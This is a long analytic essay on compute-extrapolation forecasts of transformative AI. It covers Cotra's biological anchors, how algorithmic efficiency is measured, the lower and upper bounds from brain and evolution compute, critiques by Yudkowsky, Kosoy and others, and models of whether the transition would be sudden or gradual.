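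A developer can have plenty of compute even if its training runs are small. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic probably had the equivalent of more than a million H100s at the end of 2025. A million chips perform 10²⁶ FLOP in little more than a day at the 10¹⁵ useful FLOP/s per chip that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assume. Developers also need their chips to run experiments and serve customers. S(t) could therefore mean either the largest run a developer could carry out or the largest it chooses to, and the two may now differ by orders of magnitude.

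Kaplan added that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models have typically been too high. Such errors would bias the method of Ho and colleagues, because analysts who overestimate a new model's compute will underestimate how efficiently it was trained. For example, if estimates were accurate for one year's models but five times too high for models released two years later, the true annual efficiency gain would be 2.2 times the measured one. Kaplan concluded that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent growth in capabilities, although he called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

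Progress may also have accelerated. OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since February 2026, about seven times as fast. More compute, better algorithms and more suitable training data would all lower this loss, so we cannot tell from the trend alone which of them sped up.

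### Whether better algorithms count as extra compute

Multiplying the three factors treats a better algorithm as equivalent to more compute. Researchers measure this equivalence as a compute-equivalent gain. If a new method needs only C/*f* FLOP to match what an old one does with C FLOP, the gain is *f*. A single efficiency figure for each year makes sense only if *f* is about the same at every scale and the old method could reach the required performance at all.

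In a 2021 online discussion of Cotra's report, the alignment researchers Vanessa Kosoy and Mark Xu debated whether extra compute could make up for old algorithms. Kosoy doubted it. She asked whether alpha–beta pruning, the search method of classic chess programs, could match AlphaGo at Go with any reasonable amount of extra compute, and whether 1960s chatbots like ELIZA, which followed simple rules, could compete with GPT-3 at any scale.

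Xu replied that each algorithm benefits from more compute within a certain range, and that returns fall steeply above it. Within the old algorithm's range, the new one may be only slightly better. Its main contribution is a wider range, which lets performance keep rising with compute as before. Xu therefore credited compute with most of the progress, even though new algorithms had made the compute usable.

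Kosoy pointed out that Xu's picture requires researchers to find a suitable algorithm soon after the compute for it becomes available. It also requires very different algorithms to continue the same smooth curve, which she saw no reason to expect. She accepted that the picture could justify using the brain as an upper bound, because if people always find the best algorithm for the compute they have, they should match the brain with no more compute than it uses. But Cotra gave most of the weight to networks trained with 2020 methods, and those methods might stop improving before they reached human level.

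Xu thought a forecaster could still convert each later year's FLOP into 2020 FLOP at a smoothly rising rate, and that the hard part was estimating the requirement. Kosoy answered that the conversion itself would fail if 2020 methods level off below human performance, because no reasonable amount of 2020 FLOP would then be equivalent to a successful run with later methods. Another participant said that 10³⁵ FLOP would probably be enough with 2020 methods. Kosoy replied that she had asked what the number meant, not how large it was.

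Kosoy is right that the unit has a clear meaning only if 2020 methods could eventually succeed. Cotra's distribution partly allows for their failure by putting 10% of its weight on requirements beyond every anchor. So far, the practical evidence favours Xu. Alexander notes in Astral Codex Ten that the scaling laws have mostly held and that, as of 2026, nothing has replaced deep learning. This shows that the conversion has been usable over the range of compute developers have covered since 2020, but not that it holds up to 10³⁴ FLOP.

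### The chess-engine experiments

Chess programs are easier to test because old ones still run on new computers. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, used experiments he commissioned from Michael Hippke to compare Fritz, the 1995 world computer chess champion, with Stockfish 8, an engine from about 20 years later. He chose a version of Stockfish without a neural network so that the compute used to develop the engine would not affect the comparison.

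A team in 1995 could have won with about a fiftieth of the winner's compute if it had the modern program, or for less than a thousandth of the winner's spending on compute if it had modern hardware. Over 20 years, these gains average about 22% a year from software and at least 41% a year from hardware, so hardware looks much more important.

The opposite is true if the target is the level of play in 2015. The old program gains so little from extra compute that it effectively cannot reach that level, so the compute-equivalent gain from modern software is enormous. Both comparisons use the same two programs and differ only in the target. Forecasting transformative AI requires knowing the gain at a level that no system has yet reached, whereas measurements of past progress use levels that older systems could reach.

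### Gains that grow with scale

Language models show a similar pattern. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) is the source of a widely used estimate that algorithms became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. The paper fits a statistical model to 103 transformers and 127 other networks. In that model, the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, accounts for a sevenfold gain, or about a fifth of the total on a logarithmic scale.

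Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the 22,000-fold gain experimentally. They changed the components of a small transformer one at a time, and most changes improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains implied that a modern transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, the leading type of language model before the transformer, but the measured gain was only 7.9-fold. Even when they included published estimates for improvements they could not test, the total gain at small scale was less than 100-fold.

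They then trained LSTMs and transformers of various sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolated to the training runs of 2023, at about 10²² FLOP, the ratio grows to 352. Switching from the scaling recipe of Kaplan and colleagues to Chinchilla's contributes another factor of 3.7, and the other improvements contribute 2.6. Multiplied together, these factors give a total of about 3,400. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that total comes from the two changes whose value grows with compute, the transformer and the Chinchilla recipe.

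The largest of these factors is uncertain because the networks had fewer than 30 million parameters. A small error in the LSTM's scaling exponent changes the result considerably, and researchers might find better ways to train large LSTMs. The evidence that gains increase with scale is stronger than the evidence for the figure of 352.

Scale dependence can also create the appearance of algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer that uses more compute each year to train the same type of modern transformer by the same method. Its algorithmic efficiency grows by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but stays constant at twice that of a standard transformer. A forecaster who measures progress against an old baseline may therefore count some of the growth in compute a second time, as algorithmic progress.

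Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that the error is small if the baseline is recent. In his invented example, a company's best model uses 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Matching the 2026 model with 2025 methods would take 10²⁶ FLOP, so the new methods look about three times as efficient. At 10²⁵ FLOP, the new methods are 2.5 times as efficient, because the old ones would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match the result. Davidson guesses that AI companies measure their progress over such short periods, and he asks them to publish the data that would settle the question.

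Which measurement a forecaster needs depends on whether compute keeps growing. While training runs keep growing, the larger figure is appropriate because new methods will run at greater scale. If physical compute stops growing, algorithmic progress may slow too, and the supply projection would lose growth from both. If algorithmic gains in the slowdown example above also fall from 3.0 to 1.3 times a year in 2029, supply reaches 10³⁴ FLOP in 2034 instead of 2031, and 10³⁸ FLOP in 2052 instead of 2038. Ho and colleagues assume that algorithmic gains are the same at every scale and acknowledge that they lack the data to test this.

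### Compute spent while a model runs

Effective compute measures only training, but developers can also improve results by letting a model compute for longer before it answers. Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, learn to do this through reinforcement learning. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that this improved results as much as using about ten times the pretraining compute, although each answer costs substantially more.

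*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3. Their pretraining loss was about the same, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149. On Ho and colleagues' capability scale, GPT-4o scores 1.77 and o3 at its high setting scores 2.51. By their formula, that gap corresponds to e^(0.74/0.168), or about 80, times as much training compute. Forecasters could therefore report no growth in effective compute between the two models if they measure it by loss, or 80-fold growth if they measure it by capability.

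Progress across the industry sped up at about the same time. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index of AI capabilities began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared and developers began to rely more on reinforcement learning. A projection of training compute alone would not have predicted this acceleration.

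Counting these gains as algorithmic efficiency hides the extra compute that a transformative model would need for every task. Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips in operation at the end of 2025 were equivalent to about 16 million H100s, or 1.6 × 10²² FLOP/s. If a transformative model needed the 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second that Cotra assumed, those chips could run 1.6 million copies at human speed. If it needed ten times as much because it reasoned at length, they could run only 160,000. Longer reasoning may therefore let a developer reach human-level performance with less training compute, but delay the date when enough copies can run to transform the economy.

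## What the two ends of the scale establish, and the objections

The dates from compute-extrapolation models depend on growth rates and anchors that can easily be wrong, but the claims about the two ends of the scale need far less precision. At the low end, a system with much less computation than a brain is unlikely to match people at most of what they do. At the high end, a project with more computation than evolution used should have enough to produce transformative AI.

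### The low end

By Cotra's figures, a network larger than a bee's brain but smaller than a mouse's performs about 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second, a hundred-thousandth of what she assumes for a transformative model. No known animal with a brain that small does anything like science, even though evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to improve small brains and they need less food than large ones. The history of AI supports the same conclusion. Karnofsky (2021), in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, uses the scale to explain why AI systems seemed unimpressive around 2011, and why those of 2021 could do many impressive things but still fell far short of people.

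The claim is about the full range of human work, because a pocket calculator can outperform everyone at a single task, arithmetic, with far less computation than a bee uses. It is also about what people are likely to invent, which is narrower than what is possible. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, an imaginary debate with past forecasters, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021) describes a textbook from the future that explains how to build human-level AI on a 1995 home computer. He is confident that a good enough design would need fewer operations per second than the brain. A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, whereas a chip can perform a billion operations one after another in that time. A fast serial machine can always imitate a slow parallel one, but often not the other way round, so some tasks that need a lot of computation in a brain should need much less on a chip.

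Nobody has that textbook, so the low end holds for what researchers know at a given time, and it weakens as they learn more.

### The high end

Evolution produced human intelligence through random mutation and selection, using what Cotra estimates was about 10⁴¹ FLOP of computation. Researchers could copy that method, and they can also plan ahead and abandon failing experiments. If they use computation at least as well as evolution did, having more than evolution used should be enough to produce similar intelligence. Karnofsky defends this step in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. He accepts that critics may reject evolution's total as a median estimate, but cannot see how it could be irrelevant.

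The total has to include the world in which the animals lived. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, calculated how detailed a world would fit into Cotra's estimate. Her nervous systems together perform about 10²⁵ FLOP per simulated second, so another 4 × 10²⁴ would disappear in the rounding. The Earth has about 5 × 10¹⁴ square metres of surface, which gives

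4 × 10²⁴ FLOP / 5 × 10¹⁴ m² ≈ 10¹⁰ FLOP per square metre

for each simulated second. Kokotajlo thought this was probably enough for fairly detailed physics. If every one of the 10²¹ nematodes needed 10¹¹ FLOP per second of surroundings to itself, the total would rise by seven orders of magnitude. The high end would then be further away, but it would still exist.

Erdil's allowance for luck would raise the high end further. But Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term effects of AI, thinks evolution's total computation, together with evidence from fossils and other sources, mostly rules out extremely high requirements.

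One commenter on Karnofsky's reply accepted evolution as an upper bound but considered the estimate too large and too uncertain to help predict when transformative AI will arrive. Karnofsky answered that in Cotra's model the evolution anchor alone implies about a 50% chance of transformative AI this century. That answer relies on her projection of how much compute will be available as well as on the upper bound.

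### Twelve more orders of magnitude

The high end would be more useful if much less computation than evolution's would do. Kokotajlo examined this in a thought experiment called "Fun with +12 OOMs of compute", where OOM stands for order of magnitude. Suppose that AI developers in 2020 suddenly had a trillion times as much computation but no new ideas. Scaling up from GPT-3, they could afford a training run of

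3 × 10²³ × 10¹² = 3 × 10³⁵ FLOP

which is about ten times the median of Cotra's medium-horizon anchor and less than a hundred-thousandth of evolution's total. Kokotajlo sketched five projects they might try:

- OmegaStar, a scaled-up game-playing system that learns a huge variety of games.
- Amp(GPT-7), a giant language model combined with ordinary software, with an automated search for the best combinations.
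- Crystal Nights, which evolves artificial life.
- Skunkworks, which searches through engineering designs by testing them in detailed simulations.
- Neuromorph, which starts from a simulated brain and adjusts it by artificial selection until it works.

Kokotajlo first gave a 90% chance that this much computation would be enough for transformative AI, and later 80%. His remaining doubt was that scaling laws might break down, or that every route might require the long horizons that Cotra feared. By Kokotajlo's account, Cotra gave about 50% for 10³⁵ FLOP, and much of their disagreement about dates came from this difference.

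A reviewer liked the question but objected that the five sketches describe the inputs and leave readers to imagine the results. GPT-3's compute budget would have been enough to run a small version of Amp, with about 1,600 steps of search instead of 50,000, but nobody had done so, and Kokotajlo had not explained what the extra steps would achieve. He conceded that he could have argued more for the results, and said he had held back partly to avoid publishing designs for dangerous systems.

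Another critic tested Neuromorph against the 302-neuron roundworm, which researchers had not simulated convincingly. Running a hundred simulated worms for a day each, over a hundred generations, would take about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or $3 at 2020 prices. The critic argued that if selection could make up for missing knowledge of the neurons, somebody should already have simulated a worm this way. Kokotajlo replied that worms may be harder to simulate per neuron, because their genes can specify each cell individually, whereas the human genome has to rely on general rules. The critic answered that even if worms were a hundred times harder, the computation would cost only $300.

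The worm is good evidence against Neuromorph but weaker evidence against the other four projects. The experiment is mainly useful for separating the question of how much computation is enough from the question of when anyone will have it, which forecasters tend to mix. Kokotajlo thought he could have made much the same point with six extra orders of magnitude of compute. At the measured rate, effective compute grew by about that much from 2020 to 2026, but this has not yet caused anything comparable to the industrial revolution.

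### Bounding a date

Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, accepts most criticisms of Cotra's method. He doubts that anybody will build transformative AI through one enormous run of trial and error. He expects narrow systems to prove useful, attract money and data, and gradually take on broader work, until some combination of them automates enough science to be transformative. Unlike a climate model, which tries to include every major influence on temperature, Cotra's model leaves out factors that will almost certainly matter. Karnofsky therefore uses her model to judge which dates would be surprising, and does not treat its median as the most likely year.

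The reasoning becomes clearer if each possible route to transformative AI has two dates: C, when a project can afford the computation, and O, when researchers have the necessary data, training tasks and ideas. A route opens at the later of its two dates, and transformative AI arrives when the first route opens:

T = min over all routes of max(C, O)

Cotra's model estimates C for one route. A route that needs less computation can only make T earlier, while missing data or ideas can only delay it. In a passage that Karnofsky quotes, Cotra expected her model to overstate the probability of transformative AI in the very short term, such as by 2025, because a few years leaves little time to prepare everything else. She expected it to understate the probability in the long term, such as by 2075, because somebody would probably have found another route by then. That becomes more likely the longer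 computation has been plentiful.

Karnofsky gave these probabilities in November 2021:

| Transformative AI by | His probability | Range he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10–50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25–75% |
| 2100 | About two-thirds | One-third to 90% |

Cotra projects that by 2060, a project could afford to train models ten times the size of a human brain, even on tasks where a single attempt takes a huge amount of computation. Researchers would have had 40 years to solve the remaining problems. By 2100, a project could afford as much computation as evolution took in total, and more time would have passed since 2021 than between the first programmable digital computers and 2021.

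The percentages also include a discount unrelated to compute. Karnofsky would be "mildly surprised" if transformative AI had not arrived by 2060. For most subjects he would translate that into 60–65%, but here he lowered it to 50% because he thinks such an extraordinary claim carries a burden of proof. This makes his forecast more cautious than Cotra's, which Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022) gives as 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

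Kokotajlo disputed the figure for 2036. Karnofsky had written that early transformative AI would require several uncertain things to go right. Kokotajlo argued that a late date required more such things: every dangerous task would have to depend on long-horizon training, and researchers would have to find no way to break such tasks into shorter ones, no more efficient method and no way to use AI to speed up their own work. Karnofsky replied that somebody could have listed as many routes to early transformative AI in 1970 or 1990. He granted that models were now approaching the size of the brain, but said that GPT-3 had been available for over a year and nobody seemed to have got it to do economically relevant work much as a person would.

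That last observation soon went out of date. By early 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten, mainstream estimates ran from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and Cotra's original model had given less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the middle of that range. Karnofsky's 50% ceiling for 2036 now looks like the hardest of his limits to defend. He had justified it partly by the difficulty of paying for long-horizon training, so it depended on growth rates that the model underestimated.

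### A flat prior over orders of magnitude

In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, Shulman derives a distribution from little more than the two ends of the scale. He gives low probability to requirements below an insect's brain or far above evolution's total. In between, he knows of little reason to favour one level over another, so he spreads the probability almost evenly over orders of magnitude. This is a nearly flat prior, where a prior is a distribution chosen before looking at the detailed evidence.

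Shulman measures progress in compute instead of years because compute has grown by many orders of magnitude, while the number of people working on AI and its supporting software has grown by only a few. Vanessa Kosoy objected that even a constant number of researchers keeps adding to the stock of algorithms. Shulman agreed that forecasts should also include labour and time, but thought compute deserved the most attention.

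Suppose the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range of 12 orders of magnitude, and supply grows by one order of magnitude a year, close to the measured rate for effective compute. The chance of transformation is then 1/12 for each year. If six years pass without transformation, the threshold must lie in the remaining six orders of magnitude, and the chance rises to 1/6 for each remaining year.

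| Years without transformation | Orders of magnitude left | Chance in the next year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 1/12 (8%) |
| 3 | 9 | 1/9 (11%) |
| 6 | 6 | 1/6 (17%) |
| 9 | 3 | 1/3 (33%) |

The chance rises because the forecaster has eliminated part of the range, even if AI has not improved.

If growth slows after the sixth year to a quarter of an order of magnitude a year, the annual chance drops from 1/6 to 1/24, or about 4%. This is why Shulman expects a lower annual probability later if hardware stops improving. A fast increase in spending raises the annual chance, and he concluded in 2021 that forecasters should concentrate probability in the following decade or so.

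The high end matters too. If the range were 18 orders of magnitude instead of 12, the chance for each remaining year would be only 1/12 after six years without transformation. The forecaster may also doubt that there is a high end. If there is a 10% chance that no amount of compute would be enough, the chance for each year starts at 7.5%. After six years without transformation, the chance for each remaining year is 0.075/0.55, or about 14%, and the chance that no amount of compute would be enough has risen from 10% to 18%.

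Cotra's much more elaborate model behaves similarly. A commenter who disclosed being married to her described the result as a broad distribution with about 5% of the probability on each order of magnitude. The neural-network anchors cover much the same range as the one between the human-lifetime and evolution anchors, so a forecaster could reach roughly the same answer without calculating horizon lengths. The detailed anchors matter more to a forecaster who wants to depart from a flat prior.

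### Whether biology is relevant to an engineered design

Yudkowsky thinks the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the breadth of human abilities, depends on the hardware available, what researchers know about building AI, and how much hardware that level of knowledge requires. He thinks all forecasts of this kind fail because forecasters can graph only the first of these, and measurements of brains do not help with the other two.

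He compares computation with electric power. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because computers and brains use energy so differently. He argues that they also use computation very differently, and that people take the comparison of computation seriously only because they know less about it. He dismisses evolution's total computation on the same grounds, writing of an estimate of 10⁴³ operations that "It's just not a relevant fact".

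Karnofsky answers in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that power use would be worth studying if it tracked AI's abilities as computation does and no better measure were available. AI would have to improve steadily as it used more power, show roughly insect-like abilities at insect-like power, and start succeeding at vision and speech as its power use came within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's. He sees more reason to expect scientists to match the brain's efficiency in using computation than its efficiency in using power.

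This is a good reply to the comparison with watts, since scaling laws relate performance to compute, but it does not answer the point about knowledge. Yudkowsky argued that researchers always look for methods that need less compute, so the most efficient route known in 2020 would predictably not be the most efficient one known in 2040. He said that estimates move over time from the compute needed to repeat evolution towards the compute needed to run one brain, and that the invention of modern training methods had already covered about ten of the orders of magnitude between them. He advised against using the remaining distance to calculate a date.

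Better knowledge lowers the requirement, so this part of the critique affects the dates but doesn't challenge the high end. Yudkowsky has an imaginary spokesman for Open Philanthropy object that if the estimate is predictably too high, it must be some kind of upper bound. Yudkowsky admits there is "some justice" in that, but he separates two claims. He says that biology tells us very little about timing, and that he thinks Cotra's dates are too late for other reasons.

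Yudkowsky did attack the upper bound directly once. He suspected that a network of GPT-3's design, scaled up to Cotra's size and trained with the methods of the time, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. If so, plentiful compute would not help people who knew only those methods. Karnofsky thought a design "not too far off" from GPT would probably work, given decades to develop new techniques and training environments. The evidence since then favours Karnofsky, because the scaling laws have mostly held. But developers have also changed their methods considerably, and nobody has trained the exact network Yudkowsky described. Even if he was right about that network, the argument from evolution would still hold, because it does not depend on neural networks trained in this way.

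Astral Codex Ten gives Yudkowsky credit for a different argument. He expected that either deep learning would succeed quickly or researchers would replace it well before the 2050s, and that either way transformative AI would arrive earlier than Cotra estimated. As of 2026, the first possibility looked much more likely.

### The flight analogy

Aircraft are a test case for whether a biological quantity can help to date an engineered invention. Kokotajlo imagines a forecaster before 1903 who treats an engine's power-to-weight ratio as the key to flight, and predicts flying machines soon after engines match the muscles of birds. The motor of the Wright brothers' 1903 Flyer did have a power-to-weight ratio close to that of bird muscle, even though aeroplanes do not flap their wings and their engines work nothing like muscle. Data that Kokotajlo's research assistant collected also showed engines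 reaching that ratio at around that time.

A critic replied that the match was off by a factor of ten, and that Kokotajlo had explained an event whose date he already knew. Kokotajlo had guessed that the ratio would match before he looked up the figures, but he chose the ratio knowing that it matters for flight. A forecaster in 1880 might have picked wing area instead, and it is easy to overlook inventions that did not arrive when machines matched biology. Yudkowsky uses the airplane to show how badly people predict when such inventions will arrive, since shortly before the first flight even well-informed people thought it was 50 years away.

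Accuracy to within a factor of ten would be impressive in this field. If compute grows tenfold a year, an error of that size shifts the forecast by one year. The analogy refutes the claim that biological quantities can never inform engineering forecasts, but one example chosen in hindsight cannot show how often they do.

### Data, environments and ideas

Karnofsky considers a shortage of data and training environments one of the most compelling objections, stronger than the points Yudkowsky concentrates on. A commenter on his reply argued that GPT-3 was a lucky case because people had already written enormous amounts of text, and predicting the next word was a simple way to train a network on it. According to the commenter, nobody knew what data would teach a network to run a research project, or how to tell whether an existing data set contained enough of the right information.

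Kokotajlo answered that developers can usually buy data. A company that spends $10 billion on computation for one training run could spend another $1 billion employing 2,000 trained professionals for five years, at $100,000 a year each, to build environments and collect examples. He added that people need very little data, but the commenter replied that people start with a brain shaped by evolution, which an untrained network lacks.

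Karnofsky agreed with the commenter on most of these points but still accepted forecasts close to Cotra's. He thought developers had concentrated on compute because it was scarce, and he expected them to turn to data once compute was plentiful. They would then have decades to find it. He also thought that much of the difficulty of the human environment came from competition with other people, which developers might reproduce by having AI systems compete with one another.

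The objection mainly affects the middle of the scale and the dates. A project that can afford to train a brain-sized network may have to wait years for suitable tasks, so O comes later than C. The objection has less force at the high end, because evolution needed no data except the world and its inhabitants, and a project that can simulate both would generate its own experience. A shortage of *ideas* is harder to dismiss there, since somebody still has to design a world in which selection favours intelligence, and the argument from evolution provides no method for doing so.

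### Moore's law and Platt's law

The blogger nostalgebraist objected that Cotra's model, despite its detail, mainly restates Moore's law, the long-running tendency of computers to get cheaper and faster. If computation keeps getting cheaper for long enough, any requirement becomes affordable, including all the computation performed by evolution. In Cotra's model, the probability of transformative AI by 2100 is 34% if hardware does not improve after 2020, 52% if it improves by about three orders of magnitude, and 78% if it improves by about seven.

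Both increases come to about six percentage points per order of magnitude, as one would expect from a nearly flat distribution. The charge is partly right, because hardware accounts for more than half of the probability by 2100 and Cotra was not an expert on chips. But the model still gives a large probability, 34%, with no progress in hardware, and the hardware forecast matters less for the next 10 or 20 years than for the end of the century.

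Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that he never fully understood the objection. He argued that every forecast depends on background assumptions, such as that no meteor hits the Earth, and that Cotra's model still turns continued progress into a date. But he agreed with nostalgebraist that an elaborate model can depend on one or two rough guesses. Nostalgebraist had mentioned algorithmic progress almost in passing as another weak input, and it turned out to cause most of the error.

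Yudkowsky suspected that the conclusion had shaped the guesses used to reach it. He cited Platt's law, the writer Charles Platt's half-joking observation that forecasts always put human-level AI about 30 years away. Cotra's median, 2050, was 30 years away in 2020, and Yudkowsky suggested that adjustable inputs, such as the rate of algorithmic progress, had allowed the estimate to land there. Karnofsky replied that his own median was 40 years away and that other readers of the report had arrived at 15 or less. He also thought "a few decades" had been a reasonable answer for several decades. A commenter who excluded predictions later than 2100 found that the median forecast was 25 years ahead, so the pattern holds, but only loosely.

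Platt's law is a reason to distrust any model's median. It has no bearing on how much computation evolution used or on what an insect-sized network can do. Nostalgebraist's objection has no bearing on these either, but it does affect how useful the high end is. If rising factory costs or physical limits stop the supply of compute from growing past 10³³ FLOP, the claim that 10⁴¹ FLOP would be enough may be true and still not give a date.

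## Why the two ends leave the transition undetermined

Suppose the claims about both ends of the scale are true and the supply of compute keeps growing. Let f(C) be AI's impact on society at effective compute C, as a fraction of the full impact of transformative AI. Then f is near 0 when C is far below the threshold and near 1 when C is far above it, but these conditions don't restrict f in between. A forecaster who knew both ends perfectly could therefore still be unable to tell whether the change will take a week or a generation.

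### One threshold, several curves

A simple formula covers a wide range of possibilities:

f(C) = Cⁿ / (Cⁿ + Rⁿ)

Impact reaches half its full value when C equals R, and *n* sets how steeply it rises. The rise from 10% to 90% of full impact spans about 1.9/*n* orders of magnitude. Different ideas about what holds AI back lead to different curves:

- **A step**, with a very large *n*. AI lacks one essential ability, and everything becomes possible once it has it.
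- **A steep S-curve.** The tasks that matter most all require similar amounts of compute.
- **A slow rise.** The requirements of different tasks vary widely, so AI takes over work task by task.

Both gradual and steep curves fit the two ends. If compute supply grows tenfold a year from GPT-3's 10^23.5 FLOP in 2020, it reaches 10^33.5 FLOP in 2030. Suppose that is the midpoint, R, and the rise is gradual, spanning eight orders of magnitude. Impact is then 0.5% of its full value at 10^24 FLOP, the computation of a human lifetime, and 98% at 10^41 FLOP, Cotra's estimate for evolution. Steeper curves come even closer to 0% and 100% at those points, so the ends don't determine which curve is right.

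The dates differ a great deal, however. If the rise spans *w* orders of magnitude and compute grows by *g* orders of magnitude a year, the rise lasts *w*/*g* years, half of them before the midpoint. Davidson uses the same arithmetic in a summary for Open Philanthropy, where the length of the transition is roughly distance divided by average speed. With the midpoint at the start of 2030, impact rises from 10% to 90% over these periods:

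| Span of the rise | Growth of one order of magnitude a year | Growth of a quarter of an order of magnitude a year |
|---|---|---|
| None (a step) | Start of 2030 | Start of 2030 |
| 1 order of magnitude | Mid-2029 to mid-2030 | 2028 to 2032 |
| 4 orders of magnitude | 2028 to 2032 | 2022 to 2038 |
| 8 orders of magnitude | 2026 to 2034 | 2014 to 2046 |

A compute-extrapolation model that places the threshold at the midpoint would give the same date, 2030, in every case. The period from 2028 to 2032 appears twice, once for a fairly steep curve with slow compute growth and once for a flatter curve with fast growth. The shape of the curve therefore can't be inferred from the length of a transition in years without also knowing how fast compute was growing.

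The dates in the right-hand column are for compute that has always grown slowly. If growth instead drops to the slow rate at the midpoint, each rise begins on the date in the middle column and ends on the date in the right-hand one. A rise of four orders of magnitude would begin in 2028 and end in 2038, with the first half taking two years and the second half taking eight.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates how much such a slowdown could delay AI progress. It starts from METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete, and assumes that algorithms improve only as fast as investment in compute allows. Under OpenAI's projection of its compute, AI would complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability seven years later than a simple extension of the trend suggests. The assumption about algorithms rules out a runaway in which AI improves its own software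 without more compute. If such a runaway is possible, the delay could be much shorter.

When a transition starts also depends partly on how it is defined. Davidson dates the start from when AI can perform 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value. He considers 5% too low, because a single success such as automated driving could account for it, and 50% too high, because AI might already be close to transformative by then. On the eight-order curve with fast growth, impact passes 5% in the second half of 2024 and 20% in the middle of 2027. On the one-order curve, it passes the two thresholds only four months apart, so the choice of threshold matters more when the change is gradual.

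The formula still leaves out many possibilities, because f does not have to rise steadily. AI might have half of its full impact at 10³⁰ FLOP and the other half at 10³⁷ FLOP, with no change over the seven orders of magnitude between them. Both ends would still hold. The plateau would last seven years with fast growth and 28 with slow growth, and people during it might reasonably conclude that AI had reached its limit.

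### How uncertainty can look like gradual change

Forecasts from these models are usually smooth curves, with a probability that climbs a little every year, but a smooth forecast is no evidence of smooth change. Suppose that impact is a step at an unknown threshold R, and let G(C) be the probability that R is at or below C. The expected impact at compute C is then

1 × Pr[R ≤ C] + 0 × Pr[R > C] = G(C)

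Now suppose that a second forecaster knows for certain that impact rises gradually along the curve f, and that f is the same curve as G. The expected impact at compute C is again G(C), so this forecaster would draw the same graph as one who expects a sudden jump but does not know where it will occur.

The two forecasters would disagree about what people will experience. Suppose G rises evenly over the ten orders of magnitude between 10²⁸ and 10³⁸ FLOP. At 10³³ FLOP, the first forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that AI has transformed society and a 50% chance that it has had no impact. The second is sure that AI has had exactly half its full impact. If AI has had no impact by then, the first forecaster gives a 20% chance that the next order of magnitude brings the entire transformation, while the second must conclude that the curve was wrong.

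Most forecasters are probably unsure about both the location of the curve and its steepness. If the uncertainty about location follows a bell curve and f has the matching S-shape, the spans combine like the sides of a right triangle:

span of the forecast = √(span of the uncertainty² + span of the change²)

Suppose that the middle 80% of the distribution for R covers ten orders of magnitude, the distance from Cotra's short-horizon anchor to her evolution anchor. The forecast then rises from 10% to 90% over ten orders of magnitude if the change is a step, and over 10.8 if the change itself spans four. That difference is too small to notice when the inputs are as rough as Cotra's, so the uncertainty about R makes it almost impossible to learn the shape of the transition from the forecast.

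The assumed shape of f also affects how a forecaster should update on past training runs. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* adjusts its distribution because training runs of about 10²⁵ FLOP had not produced transformative AI, which treats the requirement as a threshold that those runs had failed to reach. If f is a step, the absence of any impact at 10²⁵ FLOP shows only that R is higher than that. But if AI had less than 1% of its full impact at that level and the rise spans four orders of magnitude, the midpoint must be above 10^29.2 FLOP. If the rise spans eight, the midpoint must be above 10^33.4 FLOP. Seeing little or no impact so far is therefore a much stronger reason to expect a high midpoint if change is gradual than if it is sudden.

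### Which event the date refers to

The "date of transformative AI" can mean the year a training run becomes affordable, the year somebody finishes the model, the year organisations deploy it, or the year it changes the economy. Cotra's model estimates the first. She told Filan that she used affordability as a proxy for the arrival of transformative AI because she could estimate a median for it, and that the actual arrival might come earlier or later than that.

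Filan asked about the delay between affording a training run and finishing it. A run of 10³⁰ FLOP on a computer that performs 10²⁰ FLOP/s would take 10¹⁰ seconds, or more than 300 years. Cotra suspected that the delay would be much shorter because developers can do most of the work in parallel. A developer training on 100 million data points can often process 100,000 at once, so the run needs only 1,000 sequential steps.

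How much this helps depends on the horizon length. If each data point contains one second of experience and the model runs at human speed, 1,000 steps take about 17 minutes. If each contains a year of experience, they take 1,000 years, and the model would have to run a thousand times faster than a person to finish in one year. Cotra was unsure whether parallel processing would solve the problem for long horizons or for a rerun of evolution, and she had not modelled the delay in detail. She noted that the delay would mainly postpone the later dates in her forecast.

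Deployment and economic effects may lag capability by decades or follow it quickly. Davidson writes in his *Takeoff speeds report* that the speed of AI's impact is probably the more important question, but that capability is easier to forecast because fewer things influence it.

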